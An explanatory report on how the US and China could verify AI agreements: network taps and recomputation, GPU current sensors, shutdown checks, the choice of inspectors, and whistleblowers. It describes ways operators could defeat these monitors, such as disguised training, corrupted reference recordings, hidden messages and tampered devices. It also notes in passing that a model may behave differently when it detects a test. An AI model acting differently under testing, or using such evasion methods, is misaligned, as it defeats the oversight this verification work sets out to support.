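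Inspecting a chip's design doesn't reliably rule out deliberate flaws either. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check for such flaws, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A manufacturer can't repair such a flaw with a software update once the chip is in use. Attestation may satisfy a regulator who trusts the chip's maker, but two rival governments would also need evidence from another source.

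### Recording the traffic and repeating the work

The system in Cankaya's working draft does without a chip that both sides trust. It separates the collection of evidence from its evaluation:

1. Inspectors install taps, devices that copy traffic, on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world.
2. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator stores the traffic itself.
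3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data, and the model that it says produced the output, to a secure room on the site.
4. Computers in the room confirm that the data fits the hash, and then run the declared model on the same input.
5. The inspectors learn whether the new output agrees with the recorded one, and nothing else that the parties haven't agreed to disclose.

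The operator has to commit to its full record before inspectors draw a few cases at random, so it can't prepare a false record for just those cases. If the declared model gives the same answer when rerun on a customer's question, it accounts for that piece of traffic. If the answer differs, another model may have produced the original, or the original may contain something that didn't come from a model.

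In Cankaya and colleagues' design, each side relies only on its own digital equipment. A passive splitter, a piece of optical fibre with no software in it, divides the light that carries the hashes, so the operator receives the same signal as the inspectors and can confirm that it contains only hashes. Some fields in network traffic have to be random for security, and either side could hide messages in them if it chose the numbers. The two sides therefore generate the numbers jointly. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines them, so neither can control the result.

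Someone still has to make sure that every cable in the building passes through a tap and that nobody carries data out. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the people who enter, the cabling, the outer perimeter, and any unusual radio or sound signals. Choosing who does this work is a separate problem, because the same access could help a spy.

A tap at the data centre's boundary is meant to stop anyone from getting the results of a training run out, though it doesn't directly reveal the run itself. Nobody elsewhere can benefit from the training until either the model or its answers leave the data centre, and a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes.

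*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* gives inspectors a way to measure this. The better the declared model predicts each token of output, the less other information the output can carry. If a site sends out 100 billion tokens a day (an illustrative figure) and the second run leaves one bit of each token unexplained, 12.5 gigabytes a day could be other information, enough to smuggle out a 200-gigabyte model in 16 days. If the second run leaves only a hundredth of a bit unexplained, smuggling out the same model would take more than four years.

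This check therefore depends heavily on how closely a second run can match the first. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. After billions of additions, the model may output a different word even though nobody has cheated. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that software can predict and exactly reproduce the rounding that causes these differences. An honest operator's output should then match completely, so inspectors could investigate every mismatch without first deciding how much disagreement to tolerate.

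There are three options for the second run. The operator's computers can do it inside an enclosure the inspectors control, or the inspectors' computers can do it inside one the operator controls. The third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data that went into it. Producing these proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference itself, though researchers at the May workshop described rapid progress over two years. Until the proofs become practical, Cankaya would use computers from both sides and compare their results.

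Recomputation is more developed for inference than for training. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training, such as the amount of compute used, as a direction for future research. For now, recomputation is better suited to checking which model gave an answer than to confirming that a months-long training run followed its declared plan.

Taps between the chips inside the data centre could provide more direct evidence, since a training run needs heavy traffic between chips, but they are much harder to build than taps at the data centre's boundary. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that boundary taps would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the data centre's, because relatively little data crosses the boundary. Internal taps would probably have to be introduced gradually. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that the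 strongest versions require new hardware next to the chips, and that showing the internal traffic came only from the declared work is an open research problem.

Even at the data centre's boundary, the operator has a lot to store. A single connection of 100 gigabits per second, a typical size there, would carry about 1.1 million gigabytes a day if always full. The operator would have to keep its records for as long as inspectors could ask for them.

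### Measuring the current

Logs, attestation and recomputation all need cooperation from the operator or support from the chip. A sensor on the power cable needs much less of either. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work, draws current in a pattern that depends on the task. During training, it repeats a cycle of processing examples and updating parameters. Serving a model has two phases, reading the prompt and generating the answer, and each loads the chip differently.

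In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single GPU, an Nvidia H200 NVL. They recorded 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, along with 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier that learned from these recordings distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families it hadn't seen. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from the chips' built-in monitoring systems, across nine types of GPU.

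Both classifiers did worse when the researchers disguised the training. Detection stayed high in most cases, but one kind of disguise cut it to 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests and to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test, which looks for individual parameter updates, brought Gargiulo and Kulp's figure back to at least 98%. These classifiers learn what training looks like, so they are weakest against disguises their designers didn't anticipate.

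*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson 2026, preprint dated 24 November) tests a detector that learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no examples of training runs.

Kimpson also used one H200 NVL, which ran a single small model with 168 million parameters. The probe recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows, described each by 25 features, and scored how unusual each window was compared with the declared work. The detector flagged windows that scored above a threshold, which was set using separate recordings of declared work.

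The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor. A new window started every second, and the monitor raised an alarm when it flagged three out of five consecutive windows. On the test day, the GPU ran declared inference with hidden episodes of training that lasted from 5.1 seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

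The false-alarm figure is less well supported than the detection figure because the GPU did declared inference for only about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours. It was idle for the other 8.35 hours, and the one false alarm came during that time. Half an hour without an alarm is too short to establish a low rate, and Kimpson calculates that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 false alarms an hour.

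Even one false alarm per monitor every 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site, because separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would together raise about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could wait longer before reacting, since a large training run lasts for days or weeks and involves many chips at once. They might ignore an alarm unless it persisted for an hour on 50 neighbouring GPUs. Kimpson didn't test such a rule, and a less sensitive rule would make it easier for a violator to hide training.

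### When the reference recording is wrong

The detector compares the electrical current with a reference made from earlier recordings of declared work, so it can be no better than that reference. Kimpson found that a bad reference can cause failures that are obvious or failures that go unnoticed.

If the inspectors forget to record one of the declared jobs, the mistake is usually obvious. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. Inspectors who saw this would know they had to record again.

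A corrupt reference recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are recording supposedly permitted work, the detector accepts training as normal. It can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work, which makes it indistinguishable from a detector working well at an honest site. Some kinds of training went undetected when training made up only a few per cent of the recording. Inspectors could cause the same failure by mistake. When one declared job was included in the recordings used to set the alarm level but left out of those used to fit the detector, the detector missed all 188 episodes of hidden training.

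Inspectors can check for a faulty reference by running some training themselves and seeing whether the detector flags it. In one such test, the working detector flagged all of the openly conducted training, while the one with the incomplete reference flagged 0.17%. Passing the test doesn't prove that the reference is sound, because with some corrupt references the detector still flagged open training but missed a disguised run. Kimpson recommends that inspectors test the detector with training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible, witness the recording of the reference, and spread that recording over several days. In a rough check, a detector using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

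The detector can identify undeclared work, but it can't distinguish training from other kinds. It was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the GPU did undeclared work unrelated to AI. Inspectors would therefore have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, as nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly.

### From one GPU to a data centre

Kimpson's experiment can't show that the method would work in a data centre. A data centre may have 100,000 GPUs, serve dozens of models to customers in different time zones, and change its software every week. The reference would have to include every one of those jobs. Kimpson didn't measure how quickly the recording work grows, or whether one probe could watch several GPUs at once. A cable that supplies eight chips carries the sum of eight patterns, so hidden training on one chip would be harder to pick out.

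The probe also missed the part of the current that reaches the GPU through its slot in the computer. The margin between declared work and the best-disguised training was thin, so small differences between chips or power supplies might make the two hard to distinguish. The disguises were fixed in advance, so the study didn't test an opponent who adapts. A real violator could buy the same GPU and probe and adjust its methods until the alarms stopped. The 99.9% figure therefore applies to one GPU, one model and an opponent who didn't adapt.

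Sensors may be more useful at this scale for adding up a site's total computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests using power readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then checking that the declared jobs account for all of it. This check requires recomputation, because inspectors need to know how much power the declared jobs should have used. Kimpson reports, from earlier work with colleagues, that estimates of hidden compute are far more precise when inspectors can rerun the declared jobs.

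Measurement error limits which undeclared training runs these checks can find. At a site with 100,000 H100s, an error of 5% over a month corresponds to about 5 x 10^24 FLOP. That would be acceptable for enforcing a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but far too large for enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Even an error of 1% would leave room for an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP every month.

Measuring the size of a training run from outside is at an even earlier stage. *estimating llm training flops on the nvidia jetson orin nano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to estimate FLOP from sensor readings while the code and data stay hidden. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small computer for robots and hobby projects, far less powerful than a frontier cluster.

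### What exists in late 2026

Two test systems come closest to working equipment. Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates a testbed of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the verification methods. The red team controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures. This is better than having developers test their own methods, and the results would be more useful than more accuracy figures from cooperative operators. Amodo describes both projects but doesn't report results from either.

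Other parts have not been built. Cankaya and colleagues have only designed their gateway for hashing traffic, although they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. No published test seems to cover a whole data centre, or two governments checking each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) judged that checks on data centres could be possible within a few years with serious effort, but it assumed special monitoring hardware and a secure data centre that both sides had verified, neither of which is available yet.

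Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop of about 40 people who largely agreed on what a minimum system should contain. Operators would declare their work, and inspectors would check it using devices added to existing data centres and a secure cluster that reruns samples of the work. The participants also found the field short of people and money, and knew of almost no Chinese researchers working on treaty verification. This is a serious gap because Chinese engineers would have to examine and accept any equipment before their government allowed it into a data centre.

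The sensors themselves are cheap. Rahman's grant proposal, *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, lists a current probe at $150. At that price, probes for 10,000 GPUs would cost $1.5 million, about half a per cent of what the same number of H100s cost in 2025. Installation and the electronics that read the probes would add to the cost.

| Method | What inspectors have to trust | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 | What it could expose |
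|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved model states | Firmware, keys and the list of chips | Storage, inspections and repeating a few per cent of training | Design; even the H100 lacks sealed logs | Parameters and data, if the secure room fails |
| Attestation | The chip's designer, maker and key holders | Low on suitable chips; older ones may need replacing | On sale, but impractical for the largest models | A hash of the software |
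| Taps and recomputation | Physical security, and each side's own computers | Boundary taps under 0.01% of the site; Cankaya's target for the whole system is below 10%, ideally 1% | Pilot on one rack | Customer data and parameters, if the secure room fails |
| Current sensors | The reference recording and the installation | About $150 for a probe, plus electronics | Laboratory tests on single GPUs | A rough pattern of activity |

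Sensors are the cheapest to try and expose the least, but they produce the vaguest evidence. Recomputation can identify the model behind a particular answer, but it requires bringing the operator's most valuable secrets into a room that both sides must secure. It makes sense to use both, running sensors all the time and using recomputation to resolve the cases that look odd. Attestation can add evidence where the chips support it, but an agreement between the United States and China shouldn't depend on it.

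### Switching the chips off

If the parties wanted an agreement before these methods were ready, they could fall back on switching off the chips they couldn't check. To confirm that a chip is off, inspectors don't need to see its software, its traffic or its owner's model, or to tell training from inference.

Inspectors could do much of the checking with an electricity meter. If a 100 MW data centre is supposed to be off and draws less than 1 MW for lighting and security, it can't be running more than about 1,000 H100s, which would take a month to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could limit undeclared computing further by disconnecting the racks and sealing the power cables.

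Inspectors would have to find out quickly if somebody turned the power back on. The 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, so monthly visits would be too infrequent to enforce a limit that low. The meter would need to send an alarm within about an hour. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, which the same chips would take 29 days to reach, a check every few days would be enough.

Checking that chips are idle is cheap for inspectors because the owner bears the cost of the shutdown. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 100,000 idle H100s lose about $1.75 billion a year in revenue, and customers lose the service. Few governments would accept a shutdown of their whole industry, so the parties would probably reserve it for older chips without security features and for sites that refuse taps or inspectors. A government that won't let foreigners inspect a military cluster's software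 could instead shut the cluster down and let them check its electricity meter.

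## Outside monitors and the secrets they would see

A network tap in a Chinese data centre assures the United States only if someone it trusts installs the tap and reads the results. China also has reason to care who does this, because anyone with enough access to check a data centre's work can learn much more than that.

### Who could do the monitoring

| Monitor | Appointed by | What it could enter or see | Reports to | Who would trust it |
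|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state's inspectors | The rival government | Declared sites, under agreed rules | Their own government | The rival, but not the host |
| International secretariat | The member states | Sites and records named in the agreement | The member states | Possibly both sides, if both help to run it |
| Commercial auditor | Usually the company | Whatever the contract allows | The company's board, sometimes a regulator | Investors, perhaps the home government |
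| Embedded evaluator | Probably the company | Training systems and unreleased models | Not settled | The company, perhaps the home government |
| Independent researchers | Nobody | Public data | The public | Anyone who can repeat the work |

The United States and Russia used their own inspectors under the START nuclear treaties. A joint commission of officials from both countries oversaw the treaties and decided by consensus, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, so either government could block a ruling against itself. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has an international staff instead, and its member states elect a 41-member Executive Council.

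An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, outlines a similar body for AI. The US and China would jointly govern a technical secretariat. It would receive narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access if the evidence suggested a violation. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep the records.

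The staff of an international body still come from particular countries. In 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. A Chinese official could reasonably ask how an AI secretariat would prevent similar spying.

A commercial auditor normally works under a contract with the company it checks. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably check whether the big developers' statements about safety and security are true. Audits could help with that at home. But a rival government would notice that the company pays the auditor and that the auditor must obey the laws of the company's country, which may include secret orders.

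An embedded evaluator works inside the company while a model is still in development. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposes giving the evaluator an employee's level of access, which would make it possible to follow training continuously, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The evaluator might notice an undeclared training run that a yearly audit would miss, but only at that company.

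Independent researchers, such as those at Epoch AI, can work without anyone's permission or access to secret information. The Chinese and US governments could both use their work, but it can't show what the chips inside a building are doing.

### Why access can sink an agreement that both sides want

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rival states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though an arms race costs both of them money. Their explanation is that monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without revealing so much that it endangers the state being monitored. The argument can be set out in four steps:

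1. Two rivals may both be better off if both hold back, but each might do better still by arming in secret while the other holds back. Neither will therefore hold back without evidence about the other.
2. If satellites and other remote methods can't supply that evidence, someone has to go inside.
3. Whoever goes inside can also learn things that would help in a later crisis or war, such as where weapons are and how they might fail.
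4. Each state needs some minimum of access to the other, and can safely grant only some maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme satisfies both, and the agreement fails although both wanted restraint.

Coe and Vaynman support this with evidence from Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

The negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963 illustrate the last step. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the US wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty or spying a government could accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures.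 The treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests, the only kind that would have required the inspections.

The argument applies only where both sides want restraint, and often they don't. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects to the usual focus on espionage because adversaries have to be open to a deal before the details of inspection matter. In AI, a country with a large lead might not be. War on the Rocks concludes that an agreement requiring only advance declaration of large training runs, with no limit on their size, would suit two states that both fear being surprised. But if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would lose by giving warning of its plans, and better inspection technology wouldn't persuade it to agree.

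Domestic politics can also change a government's willingness to accept inspectors. Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*. So a country's refusal of access in 2026 may be weak evidence of what it would accept under a different government.

### One cluster with three kinds of work

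In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. The two properties that matter most in their work are how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one and how closely military work is tied into civilian industry. Cooperation is easier on missile silos, because they are easy to recognise and have no commercial use. It is harder on biotechnology, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate, although its negotiators also disagreed about export controls and research on defences.

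A large enough AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but inspecting it from the inside is more like inspecting the fermenter. Suppose a cluster has 30,000 H100s, of which 20,000 serve a company's customers, 5,000 run climate simulations and 5,000 belong to the defence ministry. Suppose also that an agreement bans undeclared training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

The ministry has enough chips to complete a forbidden run in two months if the inspectors leave them out. But by inspecting them, the inspectors may learn how heavily the ministry uses its chips, when its projects start, and what kind of work it gives to AI. War on the Rocks notes that even in the commercial sector, records of chip use and network traffic could show how a leading laboratory organises its training and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. The climate scientists have fewer secrets, but their chips can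 switch to training within minutes, so the inspectors can't ignore those chips either.

Moving the military work elsewhere would help with part of the problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Inspectors could then watch the other 25,000 chips without going near a military project, but they would still want to know about the 5,000 that moved.

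The parties could exempt a few military chips from inspection. Two hundred H100s would take about four years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which might be tolerable. But the limit would have to cover the whole country, because 25 exempt sites with 200 chips each would add up to the original 5,000. The exemption would help only countries whose military AI is small, since 200 chips would be useless to a defence ministry that wanted to use AI on a large scale.

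### Counting warheads without seeing them

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with secrets through managed access, in which agreed rules let them check one claim while other information stays hidden. New START, the treaty between the US and Russia that ran from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each side needed to count the other's warheads but did not want to reveal how its own were built.

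The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts covered the objects on its front end so that the inspectors could count them but couldn't see their design. If the hosts said that one of the objects wasn't nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector.

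Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If 5% of a country's missiles had carried an extra warhead, ten random choices would have had a 40% chance of including at least one of them (1 - 0.95^10). A government that cheated for several years would have faced that 40% chance every year. The inspectors also had satellites and regular exchanges of data.

The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic halted them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The covers had protected both sides' designs for nine years, but the US had no way to keep inspecting once Russia no longer wanted it to.

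Covering warheads worked because inspectors could still count them. But an inspector has to examine what a chip is computing to tell whether it is training a model, and that computation may be secret. A better equivalent for AI would be a device that checks the operator's records and gives inspectors only the conclusion.

### Answers of one bit

The conclusion could be a plain yes or no. For example, the device might check whether the chips at a site did any undeclared training above 10^25 FLOP during the past month. Amodo calls this general approach "structured transparency", in which monitors can check a narrow claim without seeing the model or its data.

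A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. One answer a month from each of 100 sites would total 1,200 bits a year, or 150 bytes, so nobody could steal a model of many gigabytes through the answers themselves.

Even if the device's answers are harmless, whoever built it could have added a hidden transmitter or a way to falsify the result, so both sides would have to examine it. One idea from nuclear verification is to build ten identical devices, install one chosen at random, and let the other side's engineers take the remaining nine apart. If the builder had tampered with only one, there would be a 10% chance of it being installed and a 90% chance of the engineers inspecting it. If the builder had tampered with all ten, the engineers would have to miss the tampering for it to succeed, and previous work on chips suggests that this may be possible.

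A War on the Rocks article says such a system needs "filterability", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected country can confirm what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by the inspectors to ignore anything else they see would not be enough. The article calls it conjecture that monitoring of AI computing can achieve filterability against another state.

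One reason for the doubt is that even very short answers reveal more as they accumulate. If a laboratory's weekly report shows only whether declared training is under way, a rival will know after a year when each run began and ended. It can compare those dates with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and published papers, and perhaps work out when the next model will be ready. It can also store the reports and analyse them again in five years with better AI, so the host has to decide what to reveal without knowing what a rival could later learn from it.

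Less frequent answers would reveal fewer secrets. But 10,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, so a country that received one answer a year might learn of a violation long after the resulting model was in use.

It is also unclear what should happen when the answer to the compliance question is a bare "no", which could result from a secret training run or a broken sensor. To show which it was, the host would have to grant more access, perhaps through a challenge inspection, and would lose the protection that the narrow answer was supposed to give. If it refused, politicians in the other country could use the unexplained answer to demand stricter checks or to leave the agreement. War on the Rocks warns of this kind of spiral, in which improving one part of the system makes another part worse.

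Scher and colleagues, who want a far stricter agreement, accept that verification could leak sensitive information. The Oxford-led *Verification for International AI Governance* is more optimistic. It deliberately assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that an agreement might have to cover that work too, but it still expects checks on data centres to become possible within a few years.

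The two positions are closer than they sound. The Oxford team is forecasting how equipment that doesn't exist yet will perform, and War on the Rocks says nobody has shown that it will work against a determined state. A test in which a government's own intelligence service tried to extract secrets through the monitoring equipment would be far more informative than either. There is already a reasonable case for going ahead at purely commercial sites, because the worst outcome there is the loss of trade secrets, and Fist and colleagues think the leading companies on both sides already know some of them. That reasoning doesn't apply to the defence ministry's 5,000 chips.

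### Chinese proposals and reservations

Chinese researchers have raised a different objection, about who writes the tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, complains that American institutions set most of the standards for American companies' products. Dong argues that access to the most advanced models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records, and that terms such as "responsible scaling" also serve to protect certain companies and justify export controls.

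This isn't a fringe view in China. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites an article in Chinese state media that accused the US of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel says trust is low on both sides.

In November, the US and nine partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China would presumably also oppose an inspectorate made up of those ten countries.

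Dong nevertheless wants verification to come before trust. Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, with copies held by someone other than the developer. Cryptography would let outsiders check a claim without seeing the model or its data, and third parties would run tests that others could repeat. Scientists from China, the US, Europe and Singapore would decide together what to test and what counts as evidence. Dong expects arguments to continue over where to draw the red lines and where test data should come from, and warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

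Dong's proposal has much in common with the American and British ones, but Dong mainly wants to check whether declared models are safe. The records would help find undeclared training only if they covered every job on every chip, and a Chinese government that welcomed joint safety tests might still refuse such complete coverage.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, is the most direct attempt to bridge the gap. The team includes the Chinese international relations scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong as well as researchers working in the West. The paper begins with past cooperation between the two countries, then looks at how a broad aim, such as "develop AI safely", could become a concrete claim that someone can check, such as "no undeclared training took place on these chips in October".

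Shih and colleagues discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. Methods from elsewhere in the field roughly illustrate the differences. Oversight can come from an auditor or embedded evaluator, whose honesty and access the other country has to trust. A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in people with trust in mathematics, but someone still has to show that the proof covers all the chips. Infrastructure-based verification can use network taps and current sensors in a data centre, and both sides would have to trust the equipment and its installation.

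Using the mechanisms together makes sense for the cluster with three kinds of work. An evaluator could work openly with the company that serves customers, while the defence ministry might accept only a sensor and a yes-or-no answer. A proof could connect the two by showing that every chip in the building appears in one set of records or the other. No one has built this combination. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

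*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers how rival countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. It regards verification as a suitable subject for joint research and points to the Joint Verification Experiment between the US and the Soviet Union. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August and September 1988, each side's scientists measured one explosion at the other's test site. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

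The equivalent for AI would be cheap by comparison. American and Chinese engineers could bring their sensors to the same small cluster, run a declared job with some hidden training mixed in, and see whose sensors detected it. They could use an openly published model so that neither side would risk revealing a secret.

### The monitors promised in 2026

Nothing that exists in December 2026 comes close to a joint secretariat. The nearest things in the US are two voluntary arrangements from September.

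Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Neither company appears to have announced that an embedded evaluator has started work. METR's November study of Anthropic is related, but a reader in Beijing could not check what the company had redacted.

The proposal's purpose also differs from a foreign government's. The evaluator would test whether a model in training had crossed agreed danger thresholds, and Amodei wants checkpoints that apply when it has. This evaluator would probably know how many large runs were under way and how big they were. China could use that knowledge only if the evaluator had a duty to share it, and the companies' promises include no such duty.

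The White House Accord between the Trump administration and several AI companies gives the companies until the end of December to have an external auditor, and none of them appears to have said that its auditor is at work. The accord commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines for reporting, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. The US government might therefore not learn of a problem that an auditor found, and the Chinese government would be even less likely to. The accord is also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement.

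OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their advanced models, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* stresses that these arrangements are voluntary and that CAISI can't stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order from the same month encourages developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the benchmark for deciding which models qualify is classified. These checks may be useful to the US government, but they give foreign governments very little information.

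CAISI also has a small budget. Delo puts it at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, even though American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. If CAISI spent its whole budget renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it could repeat one 10^25 FLOP training run a year.

Foreign monitors in the US might also face legal barriers. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. An agreement that admitted Chinese inspectors, or an international staff with Chinese members, would need an exemption from such orders.

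In China the government has more power over companies, but nobody has a role like the embedded evaluator's. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the binding rules give no independent outsider a continuing place in a laboratory during development. Delo reports that officials from China's internet regulator and its planning commission have visited laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Many of the people technically able to evaluate those models work in private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's internal logs. Asia Society describes the same split between expertise and authority in both countries.

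So neither government could currently rely on the other's monitors to reveal an undeclared training run. It would have no say in choosing the monitors, no right to see their findings, and no way to check whether they had seen everything. The governments would also need a way to share findings. VOA reported in mid-November that even the incident channel they had discussed in September was not yet operating, and that they still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

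## Whistleblowers and other human sources

An engineer who worked on an undeclared training run knows things that no sensor can measure. A probe on the power cables may show that 5,000 chips in a declared data centre are doing work that the operator didn't list. The engineer knows that the chips are training a language model, what the model is for, and who told the team to log the job as weather forecasting. An accountant may know that the company keeps a second set of records, and an electrician may know the address of a data centre that satellite analysts took for a warehouse.

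The number of people who know depends on what the violator is hiding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists the jobs that would give someone relevant knowledge, and the table below condenses the list.

| What is hidden | Who would probably know |
|---|---|
| False statements about a declared run | The run's researchers and engineers, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who tampers with the monitoring equipment |
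| An undeclared run in a declared data centre | The same groups, plus the staff who manage the cluster |
| An undeclared data centre | The same groups, plus builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, procurement and legal staff |

A secret site involves the most people, which is useful because inspectors have little other evidence there. But most of those people would know only a small part of what is happening. A security guard may know that a building is full of computers but not whether the government declared it.

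### Four kinds of source

A whistleblower reports a violation and usually remains in the country, often in the same job, whereas a defector leaves before talking. Defectors can speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date, and they may exaggerate to get asylum.

A recruited agent works secretly for a foreign intelligence service, perhaps for years, and can look for the specific information it needs. The service may be unwilling to share the evidence, since doing so could expose the agent. International inspectors still depend on such services. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

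Unlike whistleblowers, people whom inspectors interview haven't chosen to come forward, but they may reveal a violation by accident. Inspectors could ask five engineers separately what ran on a cluster in October and compare their answers with the log. The engineers could agree on a story beforehand, but they would have to keep it consistent when asked about details they hadn't rehearsed. Better lie detectors would help, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* advises against developing them because governments could abuse them.

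### Reporting to one's own government

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections as one of four ways to check developers' claims. Existing and proposed whistleblower laws differ most in whom they protect.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it protects | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force | Current and former workers, contractors and suppliers' staff | The employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases |
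| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain colleagues |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before Congress | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and certain colleagues |
| China's general reporting rules | In force; no AI whistleblower law found | People who report, mainly by keeping their names confidential | Chinese authorities |

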